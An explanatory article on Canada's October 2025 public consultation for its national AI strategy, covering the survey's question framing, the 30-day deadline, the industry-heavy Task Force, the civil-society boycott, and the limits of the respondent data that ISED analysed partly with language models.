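# Canada's 2025 AI strategy consultation and the use of language models to analyze it

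## What was consulted on, and what was released in February 2026

In October 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal ministry for industrial and research policy, asked the public what Canada's next national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) should contain. More than 11,300 people and organizations submitted more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions online, making this the largest public consultation in ISED's history. The AI Strategy Task Force, a panel of 28 advisers, also consulted its members' networks and delivered 32 reports. On 2 February 2026 ISED published its findings in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy: Summary of Inputs*. It had produced the report partly with language models, AI systems that can read and write text, and critics soon questioned the analysis. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June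 2026.

### Earlier Canadian AI policy

Canada already had an AI strategy, and had been the first country to adopt one. The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy began in 2017 as a plan to attract and keep researchers. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes two phases. In the first, from 2017 to 2022, the government spent C$125 million. The work, led by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funded research chairs and linked three AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. In the second, which began in 2021, the government added C$443.8 million and later another C$174 million. It continued the research programs but focused more on business, paying to help companies use AI and to develop technical standards.

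These programs imposed no legal duties on people who build or use AI. The government tried to create such duties on 16 June 2022, when it introduced Bill C-27. According to ISED's *Bill C-27 summary*, the bill contained three proposed acts, two on privacy and one on AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright says AIDA would have set requirements for designing, developing, using and providing AI systems across Canada, and prohibited certain conduct that might lead to serious harm or biased outputs.

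AIDA never became law. The House of Commons sent the bill to committee in April 2023, and the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) lists more than thirty committee meetings on it but no later stage. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament, ending its session, at the request of Justin Trudeau, then prime minister. Prorogation cancels every bill still before Parliament, as the law firm Blakes noted in *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025), and a government that wants to revive one has to start again from first reading.

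The bill also drew complaints about whom the government had consulted on it. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, counted 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organizations and nine civil society groups among those consulted, according to the technology news site BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa argues that ISED should have learned from that criticism how much AI matters to the public and how people want to be heard.

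### Why the government wanted a new strategy

Carney's Liberals won the election of 28 April 2025, and on 13 May he appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. Solomon was a former television journalist and a newly elected member of Parliament. *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (Karadeglija, 2025) reports that the industry minister had largely been responsible for AI until then. Carney had campaigned on AI's economic promise and said little about regulation.

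In his first speech, in June, Solomon said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Global News, *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*, 2025). He named four priorities: a larger AI industry, wider use of AI, public trust, and sovereignty, by which he meant Canadian control over the technology and the data. He said Bill C-27 was "not gone", but the government would have to re-examine it. BetaKit also reports that he promised not to "go into a little black box, do a consultation with 5,000 people" and then regulate alone. He was objecting more to regulating alone than to consulting, and within four months his department was consulting more than 10,000 people.

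The economic case for a new strategy was that Canada's strength in AI research had not led to widespread use. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, said in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* (2025) that eight years after the first strategy, leadership in research had not produced broad gains in innovation or productivity, and few organizations outside large firms had adopted AI. The government gave a similar diagnosis in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), which put adoption at just over 12% and ranked Canada among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale.

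Relations with the United States were another motive. The US CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel a US-based company to hand over electronic data stored anywhere in the world. BetaKit reported in *Canada will update AI strategy a year ahead of schedule* (2025) that Solomon wanted sensitive health, financial and personal data kept in Canadian-controlled data centres under Canadian law. He also wanted Canadian companies to grow at home instead of being sold to foreign buyers.

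### From promise to launch

On 24 September 2025 Solomon told a conference in Montreal that the new strategy would arrive before the end of the year because Canada could not wait. Global News' *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, minister says* (2025) quotes him as calling this "almost two years ahead of schedule". BetaKit reported that it was one year ahead, and quoted him as saying the strategy had been due at the end of 2026, which fits the shorter figure. The online consultation ran from 1 to 31 October.

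The strategy missed its first deadline. On 3 December Solomon told a House of Commons committee that it would come in the new year, without explaining the delay, according to Global News' *Ottawa's 'refreshed' AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). BetaKit later attributed the delay to the need to work through more than 11,000 submissions. ISED published its findings on 2 February 2026, but the strategy did not follow in the first quarter as Solomon had planned. Hemmadi's *New AI strategy is 'ready to go' but delayed by world events* (2026) reports that on 31 March he called it "ready to go" and blamed the delay on other issues and parliamentary business. By early May he was saying instead that the industry had changed a great deal since the consultation and that he was still meeting labour leaders, environmentalists and young people (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The strategy launched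 on 4 June.

ISED justified its use of language models largely by speed. It published a summary about three months after the last answer came in, and the government took another four months to launch the strategy. Based on the reasons Solomon gave, reading the answers was not the main cause of the delay after February.

### The questions and the eight pillars

ISED grouped its 26 questions under eight policy areas, which it calls pillars. It also divided the Task Force by pillar, with three or four members on each.

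- **Research and talent** (four questions): how Canada can keep its research edge and attract and retain researchers.
- **AI adoption across industry and governments** (three): where AI could do most good, and what stands in the way of its use.
- **Commercialization of AI** (three): how to turn research into competitive companies while ownership and intellectual property stay in Canada.
- **Scaling champions and attracting investments** (four): how to build larger AI firms that remain rooted in the country.
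- **Safe AI systems and public trust** (three): which standards, rules and forms of public engagement would make AI trustworthy.
- **Education and skills** (three): what people need to learn about AI, and how to give everyone access to that learning.
- **Infrastructure** (three): what Canada lacks in computing power, data and connectivity.
- **Security** (three): how to guard against threats that involve AI, and how to use AI in defence.

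People replied in their own words. Here, a "respondent" is one person or organization that took part, and an "answer" is the text one respondent wrote under one question. ISED calls these answers "responses". Respondents gave between five and six answers each on average, so a typical respondent left most of the 26 questions blank.

### How a consultation differs from a poll and a vote

In a public consultation, a government invites anyone to comment before it makes a decision. Canadian federal departments consult regularly, and the law requires them to when an issue affects Indigenous treaty or land rights. Officials hope to collect arguments, experience and objections that they would otherwise miss. In an interview for BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in a 2018 federal consultation, described the purpose as getting "a pulse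 of some of the priorities in Canada".

An opinion poll measures how common a view is in a whole population. A pollster puts the same questions to everyone in a sample and tries to make that sample resemble the population, by choosing whom to ask or by weighting the replies. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the polling firm Abacus Data found in 2025 that 61 percent of Canadians saw AI as a threat that could harm employment, privacy and the stability of society. That figure is an estimate for the country, whereas the same percentage among the consultation's respondents would describe only the people who had chosen to write in. People with strong feelings or a professional stake are more likely to respond to a consultation.

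Unlike a vote, in which each member of a defined electorate has one ballot and the count decides the result, the consultation could not oblige the government to adopt or drop a policy, however many submissions it received. ISED's statement that respondents "strongly emphasized" something therefore shows that the point came up in the answers, but a poll would be needed to find out how many Canadians agree with it.

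### What ISED released

ISED published three things in February. The first is the Summary of Inputs, a 19-page document that summarizes the public's answers and then the Task Force reports, both pillar by pillar, and includes one page on the use of AI in the analysis. Its annexes list the questions and the Task Force members. The second is a spreadsheet of the public's answers, which ISED listed as the "AI consultation dataset". The third is a ZIP file of the 32 Task Force reports, which ISED listed separately. There are more reports than members because some members wrote more than one.

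A copy of the dataset's ISED (2026) record on another open-data site gives the original publication date as 2 February 2026. It also shows 17 April 2026, which is when that site created its own entry. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026), dates the Summary to 2 February as well.

The law professor Michael Geist (2026) wrote on 4 February that the government had posted the experts' reports "unlike the public survey responses", but he seems to have missed the spreadsheet. Its record predates his post by two days, and Scassa credits ISED with publishing the raw data as well as the reports. She thinks this should become standard practice, since outsiders could start testing ISED's summary without first filing access to information requests.

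ISED also received close to 300 supplementary policy papers, letters and other submissions that did not directly answer its questions. They came from individuals, academics, businesses, government organizations and non-government organizations, but the Summary describes only those from the last three groups. ISED does not appear to have published the submissions, so readers mostly cannot check this part of the Summary against them. The end of the Summary directs readers to the Task Force reports and the public dataset but does not mention the supplementary papers. BetaKit's *An insider's take on Canada's AI task force report* lists "300 supplementary documents" among the results that the government released, but this may only mean that the Summary discusses them. Some organizations, including the Dais, posted their own submissions, though it is unclear whether ISED counts the Dais's among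 the 300.

### Sorting free text into themes

A language model learns patterns from a very large amount of text and can then follow written instructions, such as translating a comment or identifying the topics it raises. In December 2025 Solomon confirmed to Global News that an AI platform built inside the government was translating and summarizing the comments. The Summary later listed the models' developers as Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

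Their main job was to sort answers into themes. A theme is a category of content, and a taxonomy is the full structured list of themes and subthemes. Suppose a respondent wrote that Canada should pay researchers enough to keep them from leaving for California, and should stop new data centres from draining rivers. An analyst might file that answer under both "retaining talent" and "environmental harm". Once every answer is filed, analysts can count how many raise a theme or gather everything said about it. People have long done this by hand, but sorting 64,600 answers that way takes months.

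The result depends on the list of themes as well as the sorting. If the list has no theme for water use, the remark about rivers may be lost in a general category such as "infrastructure", however carefully the sorter reads. Even with a good list, a person or a model can assign an answer to the wrong theme or overlook half of it. To judge the sorting, an outsider would want to see the list, the instructions to the models and a sample of answers with their assigned themes.

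ISED wrote that its approach had enabled "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". Critics replied that nobody outside the department could check this because, as BetaKit reported, ISED had not disclosed its prompts, its workflows, or how it decided that an answer was correctly sorted.

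## Setting the questions, the deadline and the expert panel

ISED set the questions, the deadline and the Task Force's membership before it received any responses. Critics objected to all three decisions while the consultation was still open, and some refused to take part.

### The 26 questions

ISED printed the 26 questions in an annex to the Summary of Inputs. By main subject, 18 concern growth, adoption, investment or talent, and five concern risk or trust. The other three mix these subjects or fit neither group: how research can stay "globally competitive and ethically grounded"; how to improve AI literacy, including awareness of AI's biases; and how to give everyone access to that literacy.

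| Pillar | Growth, adoption, investment or talent | Risk, trust or rights | Mixed or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| AI adoption | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercialization | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Champions and investment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe AI and public trust | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Education and skills | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **5** | **3** |

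Some of these placements are debatable. The growth column includes a question about fair access to computing power and another about using AI in defence. Moving both, and all three mixed questions, to the risk column would still leave 16 growth questions and 10 risk questions.

The wording of the questions has the same emphasis. The word "risks" appears in two questions, "rights", "privacy" and "jobs" appear in none, and "environment" appears only in the phrase "business enabling environment". In *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*, written for the digital rights group OpenMedia, Fung said the government had asked "almost nothing" about harms and risks. That is somewhat overstated, since five of the 26 questions dealt with them. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2025), which had a researcher on the Task Force, made a milder complaint, telling Solomon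 in November that many of the questions were "commercially-oriented" and seemed to favour AI corporations over the public interest.

The phrasing of the questions also affects who can answer them. Under the pillar on champions, ISED asked, "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Own the Podium is the program Canada set up to win medals at the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver. Anyone who answers the question as written accepts that Canada should have AI champions and that public support can make them win. Founders and investors can draw on experience that nurses and illustrators mostly lack. Someone who thinks governments should not pick winners has to dispute the premise before answering.

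Another question begins, "What are the key barriers to AI adoption". The word "barriers" frames any reason for not using AI as an obstacle, even when a hospital rejects a tool because it makes too many mistakes. The question then asks how "government and industry" can "accelerate responsible uptake", which leaves out employees, patients and customers. "Accelerate" implies that adoption should speed up, and only the word "responsible" invites caution.

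The question on public trust is the easiest of the three for an ordinary person to answer. ISED asked how Canada can "build public trust in AI technologies while addressing the risks they present". Trust is the goal and the risks come in a subordinate clause, so a respondent who thinks the public is right to distrust some AI systems has to reject the question's goal.

Other questions were hard to answer. For example, respondents had to know something about chips, data centres and demand for both to say how much "sovereign AI compute capacity" Canada would need, and in what formats. Attard-Frost argued in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the specialized knowledge many questions required was a barrier to taking part.

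ISED did not ask whether Canada should adopt AI, or where it should not. Respondents could still say that AI should not be adopted at all, because they replied in their own words, and Scassa notes that ISED also took free-form submissions by email. Many respondents objected. ISED reports "strong skepticism toward generative AI", and warnings of an AI bubble appear even under the pillar on champions. But opponents had to write their refusal as a reply to a question about how to go ahead, and nobody can tell from the answers how many people would have said no if ISED had asked directly.

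ISED had a reason to ask "how" questions. According to HRD's *Feedback wanted as Canada launches AI Strategy Task Force* (2025), Solomon wanted "bold, pragmatic and actionable recommendations" for a strategy that would "drive economy-wide adoption". A ministry that has already settled on more adoption will get more usable advice by asking about incentives and obstacles than by reopening the decision. That is a fair defence of most of the 18 growth questions, but accepting it means accepting much of Scassa's criticism at the launch. In *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, she called the process "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion".

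On 5 February 2026, Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, read Solomon a passage that criticized the survey's "leading language". According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Solomon answered that the strategy was not "precooked", since he had not launched it and was still meeting stakeholders, but he did not mention the survey's questions.

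### Thirty days to answer

Solomon called the October consultation a "national sprint", arguing that AI changes fast and Canada was falling behind. "We need to update and move quickly," he said when he announced the Task Force in September, according to the Canadian Press article *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025).

Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told the Canadian Press that he liked the urgency, but that a 30-day timeline for a national AI strategy was "almost unheard of". The report, which CKOM carried on 7 October, also cites C.D. Howe Institute figures that support the case for moving quickly. Canada ranked second in the world for top-tier AI researchers, but 20th among OECD countries for AI adoption in 2023.

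Scassa objects that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. She says civil society organizations, small businesses, and individuals with full workloads at work or at home struggle to meet them. A trade association can assign policy staff to the questions the day they appear, while a volunteer group may need a board meeting before it can speak for its members. People also lost some time at the launch because, Scassa found, the press release sent them to "Consulting Canadians", a Statistics Canada site, and gave no link to the right page.

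The record turnout of more than 11,300 respondents is ISED's best evidence that a month was enough, but it doesn't show whether the people Scassa had in mind were among them.

The Task Force had more time than the public. Its members were to consult their networks in October and present their ideas in November. On 3 December Solomon told MPs that all of them had submitted their proposals and that his officials were having the reports translated, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2025). ISED published the reports on 2 February. Scassa sees the February date as a sign that the timelines were "simply unrealistic" and notes that the public got no extension. But Solomon's testimony indicates that the members had less extra time than that date suggests. They needed at most nine weeks from 1 October, and the government took the next two months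 to publish their reports.

ISED also gave some invited groups more time. Its briefing notes for the same hearing, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research (SRSR)* (2025), describe separate consultations with provincial and territorial governments, national Indigenous bodies, and groups that work on human rights, privacy, disability or inclusion. Their input was due in the first half of November, after the 31 October deadline for the general public.

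### Who sat on the Task Force

ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* (2025) lists the 28 members and their affiliations. Business holds 15 of the seats. Twelve of those members come from companies or venture capital, including CGI, Cohere, Coveo, the Royal Bank of Canada and Inovia Capital. The other three lead organizations that promote technology companies or help start them: Build Canada, the Council of Canadian Innovators and the Creative Destruction Lab.

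Seven members are academics, mostly in computer science, engineering and business, and one is a student. The other five come from CUPE, the First Nations Technology Council, an international governance think tank, a digital education charity and LawZero, an AI safety organization that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched. None of the 28 is listed with a human rights, civil liberties, privacy or environmental organization.

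Members of the expert panel had an advantage over the public. ISED published their reports under their own names, and Solomon told MPs that he had read them personally, whereas his department used AI to analyze the public's answers.

Scassa complained that only three people were working on safety and public trust. The student later joined them. One of the original three was the chief AI officer of Cohere, which sells language models and supplied one of those that ISED used in its analysis. Scassa also disliked the instruction for members to consult their networks, which sounded to her "a lot like insider networking". Private conversations between members and their contacts would probably leave no records that anyone could request under the Access to Information Act.

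A coalition of cultural organizations told MPs it was disappointed to have no seat on the panel, given the threat AI poses to its sector. Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* reports that leaders at several social-sector organizations, including the Dais, called the panel "industry-dominated" in an open letter. Even Blit, who liked the pace, thought the membership was weighted toward industry.

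The sharpest dispute was over race. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary who studies racial bias in AI, noticed that none of the 27 members named by early October was Black. He argues that facial recognition systems misidentify Black people more often and that police have made false arrests as a result. He writes in Policy Options (2025) that when he asked Solomon's office about the omission, it replied that it had "not received confirmation" that any member identified as Black. He then posted the members' portraits together on LinkedIn and helped draft a letter to Carney and Solomon, which 60 Black scholars, professionals and allies signed.

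They sent the letter on 15 October. The government added a 28th member, a Black law student, the same day, according to National Magazine's *'A clear act of tokenism'*. Christian says he objects to the government passing over many Black experts and then making what looked to him like a reactive gesture, not to the student's inclusion. The letter may not have prompted the appointment, since both came on the same day. But Solomon's office had known about the gap since Christian's inquiry, and it did not choose an established expert to fill it. Christian made no submission to the consultation.

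The government defended the panel in general terms. Solomon's spokesperson called it "a diverse group of folks from across Canada as well as across sectors", and Solomon told MPs that the members came from "research, industry, labour and civil society". The briefing notes come closer to explaining the choice of members, describing a "time-limited mandate" to produce practical recommendations the government could carry out quickly. People who run or fund technology companies are well placed to say what holds those companies back.

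Solomon also pointed to his meetings outside the Task Force. According to openparliament.ca, he told the ethics committee in February that he had spent that morning at a round table with Black Canadians in technology, who raised concerns about bias. Such meetings weaken the charge that he heard only from industry. But they gave participants much less than a Task Force seat would have, because readers can check a member's recommendations but not what people told the minister at a round table.

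### The open letter and the boycott

Several civil liberties and digital rights groups that had worked on AIDA organized a broader protest. On 24 October, a week before the consultation closed, Mckelvey (2025), in *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*, was asking colleagues to sign a joint letter. The letter was addressed to the Task Force, Solomon and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly.

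Counts of its signatories differ. Attard-Frost gives over 150 and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association over 160. The copy in the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* lists 41 organizations and 123 individuals, or 164 in all. That fits the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025), in which the centre counts itself alongside 40 other organizations and more than 120 individuals. People kept signing, and the organizers put the total at 275 in March 2026.

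The organizations include both Canadian sections of Amnesty International, PEN Canada and YWCA Canada. Most of the individuals are academics, including Christian and Jennifer Pybus of York University. Pybus had told the Canadian Press on 7 October that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the strategy.

The signatories made three demands:

- extend the deadline to 2 February 2026;
- reconstitute the Task Force so that it was more representative and better equipped to deal with AI's harms;
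- rewrite the survey as "a more legitimate and unbiased consultation instrument".

In support, they listed ten kinds of harm, including algorithms that lower workers' pay, sexual deepfakes, wrongful arrests, and data centres' use of water and power. They wanted to ask whether a given use of AI is worth its harm to people, the environment and democracy, and argued that groups with few resources could not answer that properly in thirty days. They called the process a "pseudo-consultation" and said they would not take part.

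ISED met none of the demands. In hindsight, it seems ISED could at least have granted the extension without delaying the strategy. The signatories had asked for a deadline of 2 February, which was the day ISED ended up publishing its findings. If ISED had agreed and again taken three months for the analysis, it would have finished in early May, about a month before the strategy came out. But in October Solomon was still promising a strategy by the end of the year, and granting the extension would have meant breaking that promise two months earlier than he did.

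The boycott probably kept some informed critics out of ISED's dataset, though nobody knows how many. It started late, so some sympathizers may already have answered. Fung reports that OpenMedia, one of the signatories, still sent the ministers and the Task Force written recommendations on 5 November, along with a survey of 3,020 people in its own community. At the February hearing, Thériault asked Solomon how many of the signatories he had met. Solomon said he did not know who they were, although their names had been public for three months.

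### The People's Consultation

The signatories had promised their own consultation, and more than half had committed to taking part, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada (PACC), which signed the letter. They launched the People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026. In its launch statement, CCLA (2026) invited people to say "whether–and how" Canada should adopt and govern AI, while ISED had left out the question of whether to do so.

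The organizers also ran their consultation differently, offering background reading and optional questions for several levels of familiarity with AI. They encouraged people to hold "micro-consultations", local discussions whose participants wrote a submission together, and supplied a guide for running them. They promised to publish the submissions and send them to the government. The original deadline was 15 March, but they accepted submissions until 23 March. This gave people about two months, twice as long as ISED had allowed.

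On 30 March the organizers sent the results to Carney, Joly and Solomon. The consultation received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Marita (2026), who took part in a micro-consultation and forwarded the organizers' covering email to a mailing list, writes that 12 of the submissions came from micro-consultations. She skimmed some of the others and found that many raised governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright.

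Future of Good gives examples of what participants said. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory equity and human rights assessments of public-sector AI, and transparency about its use in immigration, policing and national security. A micro-consultation run by the AI Ethical Futures Lab suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI adoption. Several submissions mentioned the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the shooter's ChatGPT account for "violent activities" but had not told the police. A Vancouver parents' group objected to people talking about AI as if it were inevitable.

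The 65 submissions cannot show how common these views are in Canada, because the participants chose to take part, as ISED's respondents did, and they answered a call from organizations that had already condemned the government's approach. The launch statement was as slanted toward harms as ISED's questions were toward growth. The totals of 65 and 11,300 are not comparable either, because one submission may represent a roomful of people or an organization's whole membership, while many of ISED's respondents wrote a few lines on their own behalf.

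The number is low even by the organizers' own standard. Half of the original 164 signatories would be 82, so either many of those who had committed to take part did not, or they wrote jointly. An extra month did not bring in many submissions, but this is only weak evidence against Scassa's point about deadlines. The organizers lacked a ministry's reach and had no power over the strategy, so people had less reason to write.

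The submissions are more useful for checking what ISED's questions missed, because a single submission is enough to raise a new argument. ISED's questions focused on growth, but its Summary still reports worries about regulation, privacy, the environment, job losses and biased systems. The Summary does not, however, contain any proposal to tax the companies that gain from AI.

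## Who answered, and whom the answers can speak for

ISED reports that 83% of the more than 11,300 respondents answered as individuals and about 17% on behalf of an organization. Respondents described themselves as interested Canadians (52%), business representatives (19%), and academics or researchers (13%). Officials and regulators, industry associations, and privacy advocates or legal professionals each made up 2% to 4%. Almost 6% chose "other", including artists, software developers, teachers and librarians.

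The share of respondents who were business representatives (19%) is larger than the share who answered for an organization of any kind (17%). If both percentages cover the same people, some business representatives were giving their own views. ISED does not say how many people answered either question.

### What most respondents left blank

ISED gives totals for three other questions. Only 1,860 respondents named a sector, 3,132 gave a location and 3,146 answered the question about age. Of those 3,146, 245 ticked "I prefer not to say", so ISED knows the age group of 2,901 people, about a quarter of all respondents.

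The Summary has no figures on respondents' gender, income, language, race or Indigenous identity. It states that "Canadians and Indigenous communities" fear losing control over creative works, but readers cannot tell how many Indigenous respondents this claim is based on.

People often skip questions about themselves, and a ministry can hardly force them to answer. In another online consultation, ISED told participants that such questions would help ensure it was hearing from "a broad and diverse range of perspectives". ISED lacks the data to check this for most participants in the AI consultation.

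### The 35% who work in technology

The most quoted figure about the respondents is that 35% work in IT, technology or cybersecurity. The Summary's table lists 645 such respondents. ISED's web page gives the percentage directly after the statement that "more than 11,000 Canadians" shared their ideas, with no explanation of whom it covers, so a reader would conclude that nearly 4,000 technology workers took part.

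The table counts answers to the question "What sector does your organization fall under?" About 1,900 people responded for an organization and 1,860 answered this question, so they may be largely the same people. Most individual respondents are missing from the table. The 645 respondents in technology are 35% of those who named a sector and just under 6% of all respondents. The true share of technology workers is probably higher than 6%, because software developers also responded as individuals, but these figures are not enough to calculate it. BetaKit correctly reported the 35% as a share of the people who disclosed their industry.

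The table's sector counts add up to 2,773, or about one and a half per respondent, and its percentages add up to 149%, although ISED printed a total of 100%. Respondents could evidently tick several boxes. A small company that makes software for hospitals might have ticked technology, health care and "SME" (small and medium-sized enterprises), which is a company size and not a sector. The web page also gives lower figures than the table for academia (12% instead of 13%) and health care (10% instead of 12%). Each lower figure matches the next row of the table, so someone may have copied the wrong line.

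Critics therefore cannot use the 35% to support the popular argument that the technology industry dominated the public consultation. Nor can ISED use the table to show that the public respondents came from a good spread of industries.

### Age and province

Of the 2,901 respondents who gave an age, only 156, or about 5%, were 65 or older. In Statistics Canada's *Canada's population estimates* (2025), that group makes up 19.5% of the population and 23% of people aged 15 or over. The second figure is the fairer comparison because children rarely answer consultations. Four respondents said they were under 18, and more than three-quarters were between 25 and 54.

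The location figures are harder to interpret. ISED lists shares for 12 provinces and territories, leaving out Nunavut, and for respondents outside Canada (about 2%), but these add up to only 87%. The other 13%, some 400 people, may have declined to answer, as 8% did on the age question, but ISED doesn't explain the gap. It also describes the figures as the location of the respondent's "organization", although far more people gave a location than responded on behalf of an organization.

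The table below compares the four largest provinces' shares of respondents with their shares of the population. The second column gives the respondent shares as ISED published them, and the third leaves out respondents with no listed province or territory. The population shares use national totals from Statistics Canada's July release and its *Canada's population estimates, third quarter 2025* (2025). Ontario's total comes from the provincial government's *Ontario Demographic Quarterly*, and the other three come from City Population's *Québec (Canada)* and Made in CA, two sites that republish official figures.

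| Province | Published share of respondents | Share of those with a listed province or territory | Share of Canada's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 39% | 46% | 39% |
| British Columbia | 20.6% | 24% | 14% |
| Alberta | 7.8% | 9% | 12% |
| Quebec | 7.6% | 9% | 22% |

Ontario's share of respondents seems to match its share of the population exactly, but only if the unexplained 13% include few Ontarians. Quebec accounts for 7.6% of respondents, or about 240 people, and would still be slightly underrepresented if all of the missing 13% lived there. A lack of local interest in AI is not an obvious explanation, since the AI institute Mila is in Montreal.

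All these comparisons assume that the people who gave a location resemble those who didn't. If Quebecers were unusually likely to skip the question, the real gap is smaller.

### Different people answered different questions

Respondents answered an average of 5.7 of the 26 questions. On average, each question received about 2,500 answers, from roughly 22% of respondents. The Summary gives no counts for individual questions, and some must have received far more answers than others.

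When ISED writes that "respondents" want national AI security centres, it is describing people who chose to answer questions about security. They may be mostly different people from the "respondents" who want AI taught in schools.

The average can also hide a small group of very active participants. If 1,000 people had answered all 26 questions, they would have made up 9% of respondents but written 26,000 of the 64,600 answers, or 40%. Everyone else would have averaged fewer than four answers each. A count of answers would then mostly reflect how much time people had, and Scassa expected a short deadline to give people with more time an advantage.

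### Why a large turnout does not help

The consultation had about one respondent for every 3,700 people in Canada. A poll can give a good estimate from a much smaller random sample, but these respondents chose to take part, and people's reasons for taking part are often connected to what they think.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 strongly dislike AI and 9,000 mildly like it. When the council invites comments, one in ten of the first group and one in a hundred of the second write in. The council receives 100 hostile comments and 90 friendly ones, so 53% of the comments are hostile even though only 10% of the adults dislike AI. If wider advertising doubled the response from both groups, to 200 and 180, the hostile share would still be 53%.

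It isn't clear which direction the bias takes in ISED's consultation. Artists who feared for their livelihoods had a strong reason to write, and so did founders hoping for tax credits. The boycott kept some critics away. These effects may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured them.

Pollsters correct some imbalances by weighting, or counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. To match the population, each respondent aged 65 or over would have to count about four times, and each Quebecer more than twice. But if age and province were unrelated among respondents, only about a dozen people would represent all Quebecers aged 65 or over.

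ISED could not weight most of the responses by demographics because it has no age for about three-quarters of respondents and no location for more than 70%. It would have to guess these characteristics or discard the answers. Even full demographic data would not make the results representative, because weighting only corrects for characteristics the form asks about. A retired teacher in Quebec City who spends an evening writing to a ministry about AI probably has stronger opinions on it than her neighbours do, and counting her response twice would give those stronger opinions twice the weight.

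ISED does not claim to have weighted the responses. When BetaKit asked about weighting, a spokesperson for Solomon's office did not address the question and pointed to the published summary and data. The spokesperson added that the government "continues to strengthen engagement with underrepresented groups and regions", which comes close to conceding that some were missing.

### The libraries' campaign

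Organized campaigns also make the counts harder to interpret. When an organization tells its supporters about a consultation and suggests what to write, the government receives many versions of one message. The participants are usually sincere and have every right to take part, but the number of submissions depends partly on how well the organization mobilizes people. An equally common view will look less common if the people who hold it are less organized.

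At least one such campaign targeted ISED's survey. The Federation of Ontario Public Libraries (FOPL) asked library leaders across Canada to respond. Its guide, *Reference National Survey on AI* (2025), noted that every question was optional and listed six for libraries to answer: where AI adoption has the most potential, what the barriers are, how to build trust, and the three on education and skills. The guide included statistics, key messages and lists of phrases such as "trusted institutions" and "judgment-free spaces". FOPL asked libraries to write 200 to 300 words per question, request federal investment and mention their own communities.

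The guide also told them to use the keywords consistently but avoid "identical wording to other respondents". It suggested drafting with an AI tool and offered the start of a prompt. FOPL's *Reaching ALL Public Libraries* asked participants to report back so that the organizers could track how many responses the sector had sent.

That total does not appear in the Summary, but the campaign's potential share of the answers can be roughly estimated. FOPL counts 652 public library systems in Canada. If one in five had followed the guide, they would have supplied about 130 answers to each of the six questions, or 5% of the average number of answers per question. If all had followed it, the figure would be about 26%. ISED does report that respondents wanted "community engagement through libraries and forums". People who like libraries may have suggested this unprompted, so the line doesn't prove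 that the campaign worked.

ISED does not mention campaigns or duplicates. It says that language models helped to "clean" the answers but doesn't define the word, and the data dictionary field in its dataset record, meant for a description of the contents, is empty. Readers therefore don't know whether ISED removed repeated answers. Deleting identical texts would have missed answers from library leaders who followed the guide's advice on wording. It might also have removed genuine answers, since two strangers can both write "regulate it". A better approach is to keep every answer, group those that share unusual phrases or arguments, and report the totals with and without each group.

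OpenMedia boycotted the questionnaire, though its community of more than 240,000 people might have made it seem the most likely source of a mass campaign. OpenMedia's *Stop Canada's "Buy Now, Regret Later" AI Future* offers supporters a ready-made letter, but the letter goes to members of Parliament and the page dates from after the consultation.

The member survey that OpenMedia sent to ministers has the same weakness as ISED's data. OpenMedia (2025) reports that almost 60% of the 3,020 responses expressed more worry than excitement about AI, and only 5% expressed more hope than concern. It repeatedly presents such results as the views of "Canadians", although the respondents were people who follow a digital rights group and chose to fill in its survey.

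Submissions on behalf of a whole membership have the opposite problem, because each represents many people but may add little to the count of answers. CDCE, a coalition of cultural organizations, developed recommendations shared by all its members in film, music, publishing and visual arts. The Writers Guild of Canada's *Help define the next chapter of Canada's AI leadership* (2025) is a single letter from an association of more than 2,500 screenwriters. It was probably among the close to 300 supplementary papers, in which case it adds nothing to the count of 64,600 answers, while a library that followed FOPL's guide adds six.

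### What polls of Canadians found

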